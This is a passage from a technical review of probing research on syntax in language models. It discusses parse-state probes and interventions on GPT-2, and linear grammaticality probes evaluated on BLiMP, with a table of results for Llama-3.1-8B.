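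Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, observed this kind of revision with a structural probe. To represent unfinished sentences better, they then built probes that predict the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of partly built trees, and at each step it either links the top two or moves on to the next word.

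One probe based these decisions on the structural probe's distances and depths, so words with a larger probe distance between them were less likely to be linked. Another passed the vectors of the top two words on the stack through a small neural network. A third, tested only on the smallest GPT-2, did not use a stack.

The researchers used each probe to push GPT-2's vectors towards one interpretation of "the party", then measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to different continuations. Only the neural-network probe had the predicted effect. At layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, pushing the vectors towards the reading in which "the party" is the subject of a new clause made continuations that fit that reading about eight times as likely. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of 20.

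Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were small in absolute terms. To check whether the edits were specific to the intended parse, they also tested continuations that fitted both parses or neither, and the probe's effects on these were harder to interpret.

The distance-based probe's failure is evidence against the idea that GPT-2 uses the structural probe's geometry to predict the next word. This evidence is inconclusive because a fixed formula converted the probe's distances and depths into parser decisions, and the formula may have caused the failure. The activation patching in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* is also inconclusive, since it measured changes in the probe's distances rather than in the words a model predicts.

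### Probes for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 train probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without using syntax trees. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made corrupted copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear classifier on the vector of each sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark.

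On BLiMP, the classifier chose the right sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model, while the models' own probabilities did so in 75% to 80%. The advantage varied by phenomenon. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Phenomenon | Sentence probability | Grammaticality probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 82% | 94% |
| Links between question words and verbs | 73% | 83% |
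| Irregular forms | 92% | 97% |
| Anaphor agreement | 98% | 96% |
| Ellipsis | 86% | 78% |

The probe did worse than the model's sentence probabilities at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Its scores therefore do not simply reproduce those probabilities.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler method on 25 models. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones, then classified new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. A probe fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 13% of the BLiMP sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest.

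The method also worked when Li and Kim fitted the probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model lost more than 3.2 points of accuracy, which is strong evidence that the probe had not just learned to detect probability. On BLiMP pairs, however, the probe did anywhere from 13.4 points worse to 6.9 points better than sentence probability, and larger models generally did better.

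These results complicate the 32-model comparison because a model's vectors can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its probabilities do, so BLiMP accuracy may understate what the model represents. Repeating the regression with grammaticality-probe accuracy as the outcome would show whether tree scores predict that accuracy better than they predict BLiMP accuracy, but not whether the model uses the information either probe finds.

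Li and Kim note that nobody has established a link between their grammaticality direction and syntactic structure. They suggest testing whether sentences on the ungrammatical side lack structural information. A structural probe would need a different score for this, because an ungrammatical sentence may have no gold tree, and Prim's algorithm returns a tree for any string of words. One option is to measure how closely the probe's predicted distances match those in the best-fitting tree. If the fit worsened at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical, researchers could edit the distances and check whether the sentence's position along the grammaticality direction also changed.
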